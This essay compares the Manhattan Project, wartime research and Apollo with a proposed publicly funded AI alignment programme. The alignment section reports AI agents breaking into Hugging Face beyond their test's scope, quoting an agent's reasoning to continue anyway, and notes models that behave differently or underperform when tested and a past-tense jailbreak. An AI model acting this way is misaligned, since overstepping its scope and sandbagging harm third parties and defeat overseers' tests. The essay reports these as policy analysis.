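# Lessons from large state technology programmes for a publicly funded AI alignment effort

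## Crash programmes, AI alignment and the comparison between them

A crash programme is a government effort that spends far above the normal rate to reach a stated technical goal by a deadline. In the best-known examples, the United States built an atomic bomb during the Second World War, landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969 and ordered Covid-19 vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. It has also spent decades on shields against ballistic missiles. Since 2023, writers, researchers and at least one official commission have proposed something similar for artificial intelligence. Some of them want the effort to go into AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers and users intend. A public alignment programme would be a large, government-funded research effort to solve this problem for advanced AI systems.

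People use the names of the old programmes loosely. Mohsin (2026), in *The Science of Moonshots*, an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, reports that several people at a recent meeting on research policy found the word "moonshot" tired and overhyped. Mohsin writes that it has become "a marketing term for ambitious science". "Manhattan Project", the name of the bomb programme, is also used loosely. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, found somebody calling for a new one almost every week, for causes that ranged from cancer to nutritional supplements. In American books the phrase was rare during the Cold War and spread only after the Soviet Union fell. Neither label shows how a programme's leaders chose its goal or knew when to stop. The definition given here uses spending, a stated goal and a date because a usable definition has to rest on things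 anyone can look up.

### What alignment is, and why it is unsolved

Alignment is separate from capability, which is what an AI system is able to do, whether or not it does what people intend. The difference showed in July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The attack took considerable capability, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, classed it as a misalignment incident. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one agent's written reasoning, which labelled the attack as outside the intended scope and then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

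AI alignment is commonly defined as making an AI's goals, values and behaviour consistent with what its creators or operators intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) notes that scientists still do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) have. Most researchers therefore work on the narrower problem of getting AI to behave as intended. Behaviour can be observed, but good behaviour in a test is weak evidence that a system will behave well elsewhere.

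Much of the difficulty starts in training, where developers reward a measurable stand-in for what they want because the real goal is hard to write down. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and this stand-in, which it calls a proxy. For example, a detector trained on pictures of cows in grassy fields can score well and still miss a cow on sand.

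In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's driving example, two models learn to drive by imitating people. Model A predicts where a human would sit in the lane of a wide road slightly better than model B does, but it handles sudden hazards worse. Because wide roads make up nearly all the data and hazards almost none, model A gets the better average score even though it is far more dangerous. More capable models make the problem worse because they can exploit subtler gaps between the proxy and the real task. For example, a model told to speed up some code may produce a program that passes every supplied test but fails on an input nobody tried. Mathematics can be an exception, because a sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs, which are what mathematicians want. Few other tasks have such a checker, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write that the field lacks a general theory connecting success on the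 proxy with success at the real task.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, concludes that researchers cannot yet reliably train AI systems to behave as intended, or explain why a system produces a particular output. Users have got round safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Testing does not make up for this, because some models can tell a test from real use, and in experiments some have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere. Older safety-critical industries often require a system to meet a numerical reliability threshold, but computer scientists cannot yet offer robust assurances of that kind for AI.

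Großmann thinks the aim itself is mistaken. Human values differ between people, conflict with one another and change over time, partly under the influence of AI, so they supply no fixed target. Even with a fixed target, results in computer science rule out a general procedure for certifying that any sufficiently expressive system will meet it. Systems that each behave well could also still harm society through their interactions. Großmann acknowledges that the computer science results concern worst cases and that developers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. The argument therefore counts heavily against a programme that promises to solve alignment once and for all, but much less against one that funds better methods and tests. Großmann also calls alignment "an important form of risk control".

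### The case for public money

The economic argument is that private firms underfund work whose benefits they cannot keep. Economists call something a public good, such as a stable climate, when one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be shut out. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI. A company that makes its model safer bears the cost itself, while much of the benefit goes to outsiders, including rivals who spent nothing. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues note that a firm that delays a release for more testing also risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. The Singapore group found that investment in capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts, and Bengio and colleagues call for faster public and private spending on safety research.

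The case for public funding is stronger for alignment work that few customers ask for, such as tests that outsiders can run or research on failures that would mainly hurt third parties. Firms have their own reasons to pay for work that makes AI reliable and able to follow instructions. Customers do not want an assistant that ignores instructions, and doubts about reliability already hold back the adoption of AI agents, according to the same Singapore document.

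Supporters also say that governments can pay more and wait longer. The claim about money is plausible. Developing a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most researchers can't replicate one independently, and few charities could match the funding a treasury could provide. The claim about patience is less convincing. Governments don't have to ship a product each quarter, but they do face elections and annual budgets, and a crash programme has a deadline by definition. A sudden, large increase in funding could also commit the field to one line of research too early, or attract people who care mostly about the grants.

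### Why compare alignment with a bomb and a Moon landing?

Several of the large American programmes were defensive. The Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s and its successors tried to stop incoming missiles. Operation Warp Speed paid for Covid-19 vaccines. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, ran contests in which software found and repaired security holes. All of these resemble alignment in that success consists largely of preventing harm.

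The Manhattan Project produced a weapon, though its founders first wanted it as a deterrent against a German bomb, while Apollo sent people to the Moon. Both belong in the comparison partly because people who propose AI programmes keep invoking them. An early example is the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme on the Manhattan model to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can. An essay in Lawfare responded that Apollo would be the better model. Kraprayoon (2025) asked for less, a coordinated federal research effort on the assurance and security of AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray.

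A better reason for keeping the atomic bomb and Moon landing programmes in the comparison is that they are the main evidence for the belief that money and a deadline can force a technical result. Anyone who doubts that this is true of alignment has to explain what those two programmes had that alignment lacks.

Energy and climate researchers have already debated whether the Manhattan Project and Apollo are good models for other public research. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* notes that Apollo had one specific goal and that both programmes built technology mainly for the government's own use. Energy research had several goals, sometimes in conflict, and its products had to survive in a market. Mowery, Nelson and Martin likewise called the two programmes misleading models for climate policy. Alignment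 looks more like energy research, since private developers would have to adopt whatever methods a public programme found. Even for emergencies, the Manhattan Project may be the wrong wartime precedent. In *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects*, Gross and Sampat (2023) prefer the broader American research effort of the Second World War as a model for some present-day problems.

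### Five questions for every programme

The programmes differ so much in purpose and size that a comparison needs some fixed points. Five questions supply them:

1. Was the goal a state of affairs that anyone could check?
2. Was the science in hand?
3. Did an adversary respond?
4. Who judged success?
5. What spilled over?

A goal is checkable if supporters and opponents would have to agree when it has been met. Putting astronauts on the Moon is a checkable goal. "Secure energy" is not, because both sides could still claim they were right.

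Technical readiness is the extent to which the underlying science is settled, so that mainly engineering remains. The Human Brain Project, which set out to simulate an entire human brain on a computer, lacked it. The project ended in 2023, after ten years and €1 billion, without producing the simulation. Scientists had objected from the beginning that the necessary technology did not exist. Mohsin concludes that a moonshot needs a clear method as well as a clear goal. But by the essay's own account, the Human Genome Project also started without a workable method. Existing ways of reading DNA could not scale to the task, so the project's first aim was to fund better ones. A programme can therefore sometimes achieve readiness by funding research in its opening phase. One way is to fund parallel paths, which means trying several rival approaches to one goal at once because nobody knows which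 will work.

A responsive adversary is an opponent, or a system under test, that changes its behaviour in response to the defence or the test. The Moon landing programme did not face one, but missile defence and vaccination do, since an enemy can add decoys to get past a missile shield and a virus can mutate to evade a vaccine. AI models are responsive adversaries in a limited sense. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test makes the test results unreliable, even if it has no hostile intent.

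Who judges a programme matters because capture and overselling commonly distort the verdict. A public programme is captured when it is steered towards the interests of the contractors, laboratories or officials it funds. For instance, an AI company that helped to write a public safety test might favour one that its own model already passes. Overselling means promising politicians or the public more than the technical evidence supports, such as telling legislators that a shield will stop every missile when the engineers expect it to stop some.

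Funders can keep control over whether a project continues by using stage gates, points at which the project must pass a stated test to receive its next funding. They can also use the ARPA model, named after DARPA's original title, which gives temporary programme managers wide freedom to choose, steer and stop projects. Mohsin links such concentrated authority to a greater tolerance of risk, provided that the managers are accountable for a defined endpoint. Outside judges of AI face a further disadvantage because developers often withhold much of what they know about what went wrong during training and how a model did on internal tests.

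A spillover is a useful or harmful effect of a programme outside its stated goal. The Human Brain Project brought significant advances in neuroscience even though it missed its target. For alignment, the awkward spillover is that some safety work may also make AI systems more powerful, as Blomquist and colleagues point out.

### What a handful of cases can show

The historical record here consists of seven programmes or groups of programmes: the atomic bomb, Apollo, the Strategic Defense Initiative, later missile defence, DARPA's Strategic Computing programme in machine intelligence, DARPA's prize contests and Operation Warp Speed. Seven is very few for a comparison on five questions. Even if each question could only be answered yes or no, there would be 32 possible sets of answers, and most would have no case. If the same programmes had both a clear goal and settled science, nobody can tell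 from the pattern alone which of the two mattered. The seven are also not independent, since all are American, two are successive attempts at missile defence, and two came from DARPA.

Selection bias is a worse problem, because people choose their examples after they know how things turned out. Wellerstein asks why hardly anyone calls for a new War on Cancer, the American research campaign. Cancer still kills many people, so the campaign looks like a failure, despite the knowledge it produced and the cancers that doctors can now treat. Suppose that twenty programmes had clear goals, and that two succeeded and became famous while the rest failed. A historian who studied only the famous two might credit their success to clear goals, although the other eighteen had clear goals too. Adding well-known failures to the sample helps somewhat, but it still leaves out the forgotten ones.

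Readiness is also easy to overestimate in hindsight, because a problem that engineers solved tends to look as if it was always solvable. Mohsin describes a 2025 method that tries to judge readiness in advance, though only in biomedicine, by searching a database of papers for signs of a coming breakthrough.

We also cannot observe what would have happened without the programme. Drug companies might still have produced Covid-19 vaccines without Warp Speed, but later, and the programme's value depends on how much later. Money figures do not settle such questions. *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that economists usually estimate what technical knowledge contributes with a simplified model of the economy, and that the answer depends heavily on how they design the model.

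A quasi-experiment, which estimates cause and effect from an accident of history or a rule instead of random assignment by the researcher, can sometimes do better. If a rule gave research contracts to some towns but not to very similar neighbours, the later difference between them would fairly measure the contracts' local effect. It would not show whether the country would have reached the programme's main goal without the contracts.

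Case histories are therefore better at refuting general claims than at proving them. The Human Brain Project was well funded and had a clear goal but missed it, and that one case is enough to refute the claim that money and a clear goal guarantee success.

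## The Manhattan Project and American wartime research, 1940 to 1945

The Manhattan Project grew out of a much broader programme of American war research. In June 1940, eighteen months before the United States entered the Second World War, the engineer Vannevar Bush took President Roosevelt a one-page proposal to put civilian scientists to work on military problems. Roosevelt approved it and set up a committee of eight. A year later he placed the committee inside a larger agency led by Bush, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which also covered medicine and engineering. The atomic bomb was one of its projects for nearly three years. OSRD eventually spent $536 million, or more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars.

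### How OSRD chose and paid for research

Bush's first condition for any project was that it help win the war already under way. He put the bomb ahead of advanced rockets because he expected rockets to matter only in a later war. Within that constraint, Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, describe a fairly loose system. Ideas came from the armed forces, Allied governments or OSRD's own specialist sections. The sections turned ideas into plans that specified likely contractors, cost and duration. The committee voted on these plans every week, and Bush made the final decision. In medicine, laboratories submitted their own proposals and panels of medical researchers graded them.

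OSRD paid universities and companies to do research and ran almost no laboratories itself. This was a radical step when Washington funded hardly any outside research except in agriculture. A contractor agreed to investigate a problem and report by a certain date, but could choose the method. Contracts were short, often six months, and OSRD renewed them if the work was going well, so each renewal served as a rough stage gate. The office could review a project within a week and let work begin under a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed a contract.

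OSRD at first wanted sole power to decide who would own the patents on inventions it paid for, and several companies refused to sign contracts. It then offered most companies the first right to patent, and the government took a free licence for defence uses. The government kept ownership of inventions made at the big university laboratories and, once a bomb looked possible, in fission research. A public alignment programme that wanted the best people from private AI companies would probably have to bargain over ownership in the same way.

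OSRD's research spending went to very few places. By the contract totals in Gross and Sampat's *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (2020), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) received 23 per cent and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) 17 per cent. Ten universities together received 61.5 per cent, and ten companies 12.5 per cent. The people who designed the system came from the institutions that gained most from it. The founding committee included the presidents of MIT and Harvard, a Caltech physicist and the head of Bell Labs, whose affiliate Western Electric became the largest industrial contractor.

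That arrangement created an obvious risk of capture. The committee wanted to move quickly, so it sought contractors that already had the staff and equipment. Senator Harley Kilgore attacked both the concentration of funding and the patent terms during the war, and OSRD's own accountants later concluded that about half of the largest contractors had been overpaid for overheads. It is impossible to say now whether spreading the money more widely would have produced better or worse weapons.

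OSRD worked closely with the armed forces, which were its customers. The Army and the Navy each had a seat on the committee, and liaison officers followed individual projects from the first idea to mass purchase. OSRD also sent scientists to the front with new equipment, because military testers working alone often misused it or drew the wrong conclusions. Relations were sometimes strained. The Naval Research Laboratory saw OSRD as a competitor, and liaison officers changed posts so often that the friction never ended.

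### Radar, the proximity fuze and penicillin

Radar was OSRD's largest programme. Scientists already understood how to send and receive radio waves, but American sets were too weak at very high frequencies to be useful in battle. In the autumn of 1940 a British mission brought over the cavity magnetron, which generated enough power. MIT's new Radiation Laboratory began with about 20 scientists and grew to nearly 4,000, and it supported work on more than 100 radar systems. Unlike the bomb, radar faced an enemy who adapted to it. Each side learned to jam the other's sets, and a separate laboratory at Harvard, with some 800 staff at its peak, worked only on countermeasures. Radar was never finished, and the Radiation Laboratory kept improving it in meetings that included both the manufacturers' engineers and officers from the forces.

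The proximity fuze was a tiny radio device inside an artillery shell that made the shell explode near an aircraft without having to hit it. OSRD authorised about $26 million for it, and Gross and Sampat count it among the office's most important contributions to the fighting.

OSRD backed two routes to producing penicillin, which British researchers had purified but could not make in quantity. Chemists tried to synthesise the drug, while companies tried to grow more of it from mould. Synthesis looked cheaper and some scientists promised it within months, but it failed during the war. Growing it from mould succeeded, and monthly output rose from 425 million units in 1943 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945. Treating one patient took about a million units. Funding both routes had a drawback, because companies reportedly hesitated to build plants for growing mould when a synthetic version might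 make them worthless.

### What physicists knew before the large sums arrived

Experiments in Germany in 1938, and an explanation by Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch early the next year, showed that a uranium nucleus could split when a neutron struck it. This splitting, called fission, released energy and more neutrons, which might split further nuclei. A fast enough chain reaction would make a bomb. But only one form of uranium, U-235, split readily, and it made up 0.7 per cent of the natural metal. Scientists could either separate the U-235 or stack ordinary uranium in a "pile" with graphite or heavy water, which slow neutrons down and make a chain reaction easier. A working pile would produce plutonium, a new element that could also fuel a bomb.

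For two years the government spent little on fission research. At least two members of Bush's committee doubted that scarce physicists should work on it at all, so the committee asked an outside panel of physicists who weren't deeply involved in it whether to continue. In the spring of 1941 the panel recommended a much larger effort and warned that results would take years. Even then the budget was a few hundred thousand dollars. When Bush briefed Roosevelt that October, he was open about the uncertainty, saying that the case rested on laboratory data and that nobody knew whether large-scale separation would work.

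By May 1942 there were five candidate methods. Three separated U-235:

- spinning uranium gas in centrifuges;
- forcing the gas through porous barriers (gaseous diffusion);
- bending a beam of uranium atoms with magnets (electromagnetic separation).

The other two methods made plutonium, one in graphite piles and the other in heavy-water piles. The scientists in charge feared a German bomb, so they proposed pilot plants for all five methods before anyone had shown that any of them worked. On 2 December 1942 a team in Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction, in a graphite pile. This proved the principle, but that pile would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. The managers dropped centrifuges by the spring of 1943 and heavy water soon afterwards.

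On 1 May 1943 OSRD handed its fission work to the Army, whose Manhattan Project was by then under Brigadier General Leslie Groves. OSRD had written about 100 fission contracts, worth $19 million in total. The Manhattan Project had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. At its peak in mid-1944 it employed roughly 125,000 people, most of them building or running plants. More than four fifths of the money went to the two sites that made the bomb fuel, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. About 4 per cent went to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs.

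The research that made the Manhattan Project ready for the Army accounted for about one per cent of its final cost. That figure is a difficulty for anyone who cites the project as proof that enough money can solve a scientific problem. Most of the money paid for factories, and most of it was spent after the first chain reaction at Chicago.

### The plutonium gun fails

The Army took over once most of the basic science was established. Gross and Sampat write that the science was already established by then, but one important piece was still missing, and that gap almost prevented the project from building a plutonium bomb.

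The first bomb designs worked like a gun. An explosive charge would fire one piece of fuel down a barrel into another, making a mass large enough for an explosive chain reaction. The pieces take a fraction of a second to come together, and if a stray neutron starts the reaction too early, the fuel blows itself apart with a feeble explosion. The early tests used tiny samples of plutonium made in a particle accelerator, which gave off few enough neutrons for a gun to work. In the spring of 1944 the physicist Emilio Segrè and his group at Los Alamos tested the first plutonium from a reactor. It contained more plutonium-240, a form whose nuclei split by themselves and release neutrons, and no gun could bring the pieces together fast enough to prevent an early reaction. By July the laboratory had given up the plutonium gun, while the Army was still building enormous reactors at Hanford to make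 plutonium.

The alternative was implosion, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium compress it much faster than a gun could join two pieces. A small group under Seth Neddermeyer had worked on the idea since 1943, when few colleagues thought it necessary. In August 1944 the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, reorganised Los Alamos around it. The shock waves had to meet almost perfectly, which took a year of work on shaped charges and detonators. The team wasn't confident enough to use the design untested, so it exploded the first device at Alamogordo, in the New Mexico desert, on 16 July 1945.

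### What parallel paths bought

The value of the extra routes to the bomb is fairly easy to see. The discovery of 1944 did not rule out the uranium gun, and engineers trusted it enough to use it at Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 without a full test. But by then the Oak Ridge plants had made only enough U-235 for one such bomb, and they had done so by running rival methods in sequence. Thermal diffusion, a fourth separation process that Groves had added in 1944, enriched the uranium slightly, gaseous diffusion enriched it further, and the electromagnetic plant completed the enrichment. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki three days later used plutonium and implosion, as would any others built soon afterwards.

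The project would have had no bomb in the summer of 1945 if it had relied solely on a plutonium gun, and only one, with a long wait for the next, if it had relied solely on uranium. Neddermeyer's small implosion group was probably the most useful of the parallel efforts relative to its size, because it gave Los Alamos a starting point when the plutonium gun proved unworkable.

This worked for two reasons that may not apply in other fields. First, all the fuel routes had the same measurable output, kilograms of material pure enough for a bomb, so managers could compare them and drop the slow ones. Second, the physical properties of the materials did not change in response to the project. Plutonium-240 was an unpleasant surprise, but once Segrè's group had measured it, the result remained valid. Alignment does not yet have either advantage, because its rival methods have no agreed common output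 and AI models can respond to being tested.

A parallel search can also fail to produce a replacement for an existing product in time. In its search for a malaria drug, OSRD supported research or testing of more than 14,000 compounds in animals. But the troops relied for protection on atabrine, which companies had sold before the war and soldiers disliked for its side effects. Chloroquine, the best result of the search, became an important treatment only after the war.

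### When the German threat disappeared

In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg which indicated that the German bomb effort was still at an early stage. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of that year because he thought the reason for the bomb had gone. He is the only scientist known to have left the laboratory for that reason. Work there sped up after Germany surrendered in May 1945. That summer some scientists in Chicago, including Leo Szilard, petitioned against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender, but they did not change the outcome.

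The people in charge had never meant the bomb only for Germany. In May 1943 the committee that supervised the project had already discussed the Japanese fleet as a first target, and the war with Japan was still going on in the summer of 1945. The project may also have continued partly because, with 125,000 workers and nearly $2 billion behind it, it had become too big to stop. We can't separate momentum from a genuine second purpose on the basis of a single case.

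The Manhattan Project's managers were good at abandoning methods, and dropped centrifuges, heavy water and the plutonium gun, each on technical evidence. But they had no agreed condition for abandoning the goal, and no one had the job of asking whether the original reason for it still held. An alignment programme could easily end up in the same position, for instance if researchers found that companies were no longer building the kind of AI system it was set up to study.

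OSRD's leaders had always meant it to be temporary, and after the war the government closed it and moved its remaining contracts to other agencies. This was presumably easier than closing Hanford would have been, because OSRD's contracts were short and its staff were mostly borrowed scientists.

### What the contracts did to American towns

Economists can study OSRD's effect on later American invention because its funding went to some places and fields but not others. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, collected records of all 2,254 OSRD contracts and linked the resulting patents, including those from the Manhattan Project, to American patents from before and after the war.

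Their basic unit is a technology in a county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of MIT. For each of these clusters, they calculated the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that OSRD funded. They then asked whether clusters with a higher share grew faster afterwards, allowing for permanent differences between clusters and for nationwide changes from year to year. This quasi-experiment depends on the assumption that the clusters would have followed similar paths without the war contracts.

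Before 1940, patenting followed similar paths in the more and less heavily funded clusters. In the funded clusters it jumped during the war, fell when the war ended, and then climbed for decades. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD patents. In Middlesex County, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, dropped to about their old level, and by 1965 were more than ten times the pre-war figure.

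Why the effect lasted is less clear. Neither patents that cited OSRD inventions nor patents from OSRD's own contractors accounted for it. Clusters that received little government research money after the war grew about as much as those that received a lot. Gross and Sampat conclude that the wartime work started a self-reinforcing process in which skilled people and companies attracted others. The effect came entirely from counties that were among the top 5 per cent for patents in the 1930s, so the contracts strengthened places that were already strong, much as Kilgore had feared.

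The evidence on jobs is weaker. Within the electrical industries, counties with OSRD patents in a given line of business had roughly 90 per cent more manufacturing employment in that line in 1980 than counties without them. But there are no matching employment figures from before the war, so some of that gap may predate OSRD.

Several things lie beyond the study's reach:

- OSRD did not choose its contractors at random. Similar trends before the war are reassuring, but they can't rule out that it picked places which were about to take off anyway.
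- Some of the growth may have moved from elsewhere. Patenting fell after the war in clusters with little OSRD money, so the local gains are not a measure of the national gain. A separate comparison does suggest that there was one: in the most heavily funded technologies, American patenting grew over 50 per cent more than patenting in Britain and France.
- The results say nothing about whether OSRD shortened the war, or whether the bomb was worth its cost.
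- The American research system of 1940 was small. An equal sum today might do much less.

In 1940 Congress let the Patent Office keep inventions secret, and at the height of the war more than half of the patents in some sensitive fields, and up to 90 per cent in a few, were hidden from the public. *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) summarises research by Gross which found that the secrecy orders kept technology out of public view, as intended, but also held back inventions that would have built on it. The research also found that companies that did not supply the government turned away from patenting in the affected fields. A public alignment programme that classified its results would run the same risk.

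### Where the wartime model fits

In separate work on how OSRD operated, Gross and Sampat prefer it to the Manhattan Project because of its breadth. They call it "many moonshots", an approach that suits a crisis that raises many problems at once. They would have liked a similar approach to Covid-19, when the American government concentrated on vaccines.

Gross and Sampat expect OSRD's approach to work best when the government is the final buyer, controls how people use the result and can say clearly what it needs. It suits climate change less well, because millions of private users would have to replace equipment they already own. OSRD was also lucky. It started before the United States entered the war, had in effect no budget limit, and drew on a research community so small that Bush and his friends knew most of the people they needed. Much of the evidence about how well it worked comes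 from the memoirs and official histories of people who ran it, some of whom were campaigning for a particular science policy after the war.

Alignment only partly fits this description. It involves many separate problems in training, testing and monitoring AI systems, so an office managing many small contracts would suit it better than one giant laboratory. The comparison is weaker for the customer. The Army and Navy wanted radar, paid for it and told the engineers what was wrong with it. A government office could not order private AI companies to adopt a method the way General MacArthur practically ordered his soldiers to take atabrine.

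The other difficulty is the science. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of Bush's deputies, thought the time for basic research was before a crisis, and that in wartime scientists had to use what they already knew. Fission was a partial exception because OSRD paid for fundamental research on it, but that research began with a discovery physicists had already confirmed and a clear idea of what to measure next.

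## Apollo, 1961 to 1972

On 25 May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back safely before the end of the decade. NASA, the civilian space agency founded in 1958, ran the programme, called Apollo. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on 20 July 1969, and five more crews landed before the programme ended in December 1972.

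### Why Kennedy chose a landing

Kennedy chose a crewed Moon landing as the goal partly because he thought the United States could achieve it first. On 12 April 1961 the Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into orbit. Eight days later Kennedy asked his vice-president, Lyndon Johnson, which space project could produce dramatic results and give the United States a chance of winning. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun told Johnson that a Moon landing needed rockets with ten times the performance of existing Soviet ones, so the Soviet lead would matter less.

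The science needed for a landing was mostly known already. Logsdon recounts in *Project Apollo* that a NASA working group had concluded that February that a landing required "no invention or breakthrough" and could happen between 1968 and 1971 for $7 billion. The group was right about the date, but the cost was more than three times its estimate. The engineering was still hard, and some questions about the Moon were open. One astronomer, for example, thought a lander might sink into deep dust. NASA settled such questions by sending 21 robotic missions to take measurements over seven years.

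A recorded argument from November 1962 shows how much the choice of goal mattered. James Webb, the head of NASA, wanted the agency to aim for "preeminence in space". Kennedy replied that officials had been claiming preeminence for five years and nobody believed them. He said, "I'm not that interested in space", and that only the race with the Soviet Union justified the expense. A Moon landing had a deadline and was easy to check, and the whole world could watch it on television. Its difficulty also didn't depend on what the Soviet Union did, although the Soviet Union might have landed first.

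### Choosing one route

In May 1961 NASA did not know how it would get to the Moon. Its early plan was direct ascent, in which an enormous new rocket called Nova would send a complete spacecraft to the surface. Another option was to launch the parts on smaller rockets and join them in Earth orbit.

Some engineers at NASA's Langley laboratory in Virginia preferred lunar-orbit rendezvous. The main spacecraft would wait in orbit around the Moon while a small lander took astronauts to the surface and back. The crew would then abandon the lander and go home in the main craft. This saved weight because the lander did not need extra fuel to carry the return capsule and its fuel down to the surface and back up. A single Saturn V, a smaller rocket than Nova, could launch the whole mission.

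In November 1961 John Houbolt, the idea's chief advocate, went over the heads of several managers and sent a nine-page letter to Robert Seamans, NASA's general manager, admitting that he might sound like a crank. Managers' first reaction was to discipline him. But by June 1962 the two NASA centres that would build the spacecraft and the rocket had studied the alternatives in detail and agreed with him. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, objected that the plan left no spare weight if the crew needed more protection from radiation. Kennedy left the decision to Webb, and NASA confirmed the plan that November.

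NASA could compare routes to the Moon mostly on paper because engineers understood orbits and could estimate weights, whereas the Manhattan Project had built rival fuel plants. NASA's studies took eighteen months and, by Webb's count, more than a million hours of work, after which it built only one system. Webb still told Kennedy that nobody could prove the choice right beforehand.

### Managing the contractors

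Companies and universities did 90 to 95 per cent of the work on Apollo, according to Lambright's *Managing America to the Moon*. The parts they built had to fit together, and a change to one could affect the weight or timing of another. To manage this, NASA borrowed a method from the missile programmes, usually called systems management, in which a central office treats the rocket, spacecraft and ground equipment as one system and controls changes to any part of it.

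George Mueller, an engineer from the missile industry, took over NASA's human spaceflight programme in September 1963, and the heads of the field centres working on Apollo soon reported to him. At the end of that year, Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general who had run the Minuteman missile programme, took charge of the Apollo office. American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept* lists the office's powers, which included design, procurement, testing, spare parts and training.

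NASA also kept a strong technical staff so that it could question what contractors told it. When Webb feared that the agency knew less about electronics than its suppliers, he set up an electronics research centre in Massachusetts. A public alignment programme would need similar expertise to judge work by AI companies.

Politics influenced who got the work. NASA put its new spacecraft centre in Houston, the home of the congressman who chaired the subcommittee that controlled its budget. It gave the main spacecraft contract to North American Aviation, although its evaluation board had preferred another company. Lambright thinks such decisions had technical justifications but also built the support that Apollo needed to survive for a decade. This involved some capture, but the fixed goal limited the damage because a contractor could not redefine success as something easier than a landing.

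### Testing the whole rocket at once

Soon after he arrived, Mueller asked two NASA engineers who were not directly involved in Apollo for a private assessment. They reported in September 1963 that NASA was unlikely to meet the deadline at an acceptable risk, and that the first landing attempt would probably come in late 1971. Seamans found the briefing unsatisfactory, and by some accounts asked for the material to be destroyed.

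Mueller responded by changing how NASA tested rockets. Von Braun's team had always proved one part of a rocket in flight before adding the next. Mueller ordered "all-up" testing, in which the first Saturn V would fly with every stage working and a complete spacecraft on top. This would save NASA several launches if it succeeded, but engineers would learn little about the later stages if the flight failed early. The team was incredulous but could not find a compelling argument against it. The first flight, without a crew, succeeded in November 1967, and von Braun later agreed that NASA could not have landed on the Moon in 1969 without Mueller's decision.

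The 1963 forecast was valuable because it came from people outside the project, and because a manager with the power to change the plan took it seriously. But NASA kept it from Congress and the public, who were paying for Apollo and were entitled to know that NASA's own engineers doubted the date.

### Money and people

Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*. Of this, $9.4 billion went to rockets and $8.1 billion to spacecraft. Annual spending peaked in 1966, three years before the landing, because most of the money went into development. The Planetary Society credits much of Apollo's success to having money early, when engineers still had time to solve hard problems. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, makes the same point about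 NASA's current lunar programme, which received a similar sum each year for most of its life, regardless of the problems it faced.

*Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023), a working paper on Apollo's economic effects, puts NASA's share of federal spending at about 0.9 per cent in 1961 and 4.4 per cent in 1966. Those figures cover the whole agency, and Apollo and related programmes took about three fifths of its money over the period. Between 1960 and 1965, the number of people contractors employed on NASA work grew from 30,500 to 376,700, and NASA's own staff grew from 10,200 to 34,300.

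Apollo had less solid public support than people now remember. In 1963 the editor of *Science* reported an informal poll of scientists with no stake in NASA, who opposed the programme by 110 to 3. Vannevar Bush, who had run the wartime research office, wrote to Webb that the country could not afford Apollo and should remove all dates from its plans. Kennedy proposed a joint mission with the Soviet Union that September, and his budget staff were discussing whether to back away from the goal when he was assassinated. Logsdon writes that Kennedy's death ended any chance of a retreat, because Apollo became partly a memorial to him.

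### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 a fire killed Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee in an Apollo capsule in Florida while they were rehearsing a launch on top of an unfuelled rocket. According to the Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*, the fire probably began with an electrical arc near some wiring, though investigators never identified the source for certain. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure and a lot of flammable material. The hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut.

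No one had classed the test as hazardous, so no fire or medical team was standing by. Time's *Space Blind Spot* quoted Frank Borman, an astronaut on the review board: "We overlooked the possibility of a spacecraft fire." The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) attributed the oversight to complacency. NASA's earlier capsules had used pure oxygen without such a disaster, but the agency had also paid for research on fires in oxygen-rich cabins.

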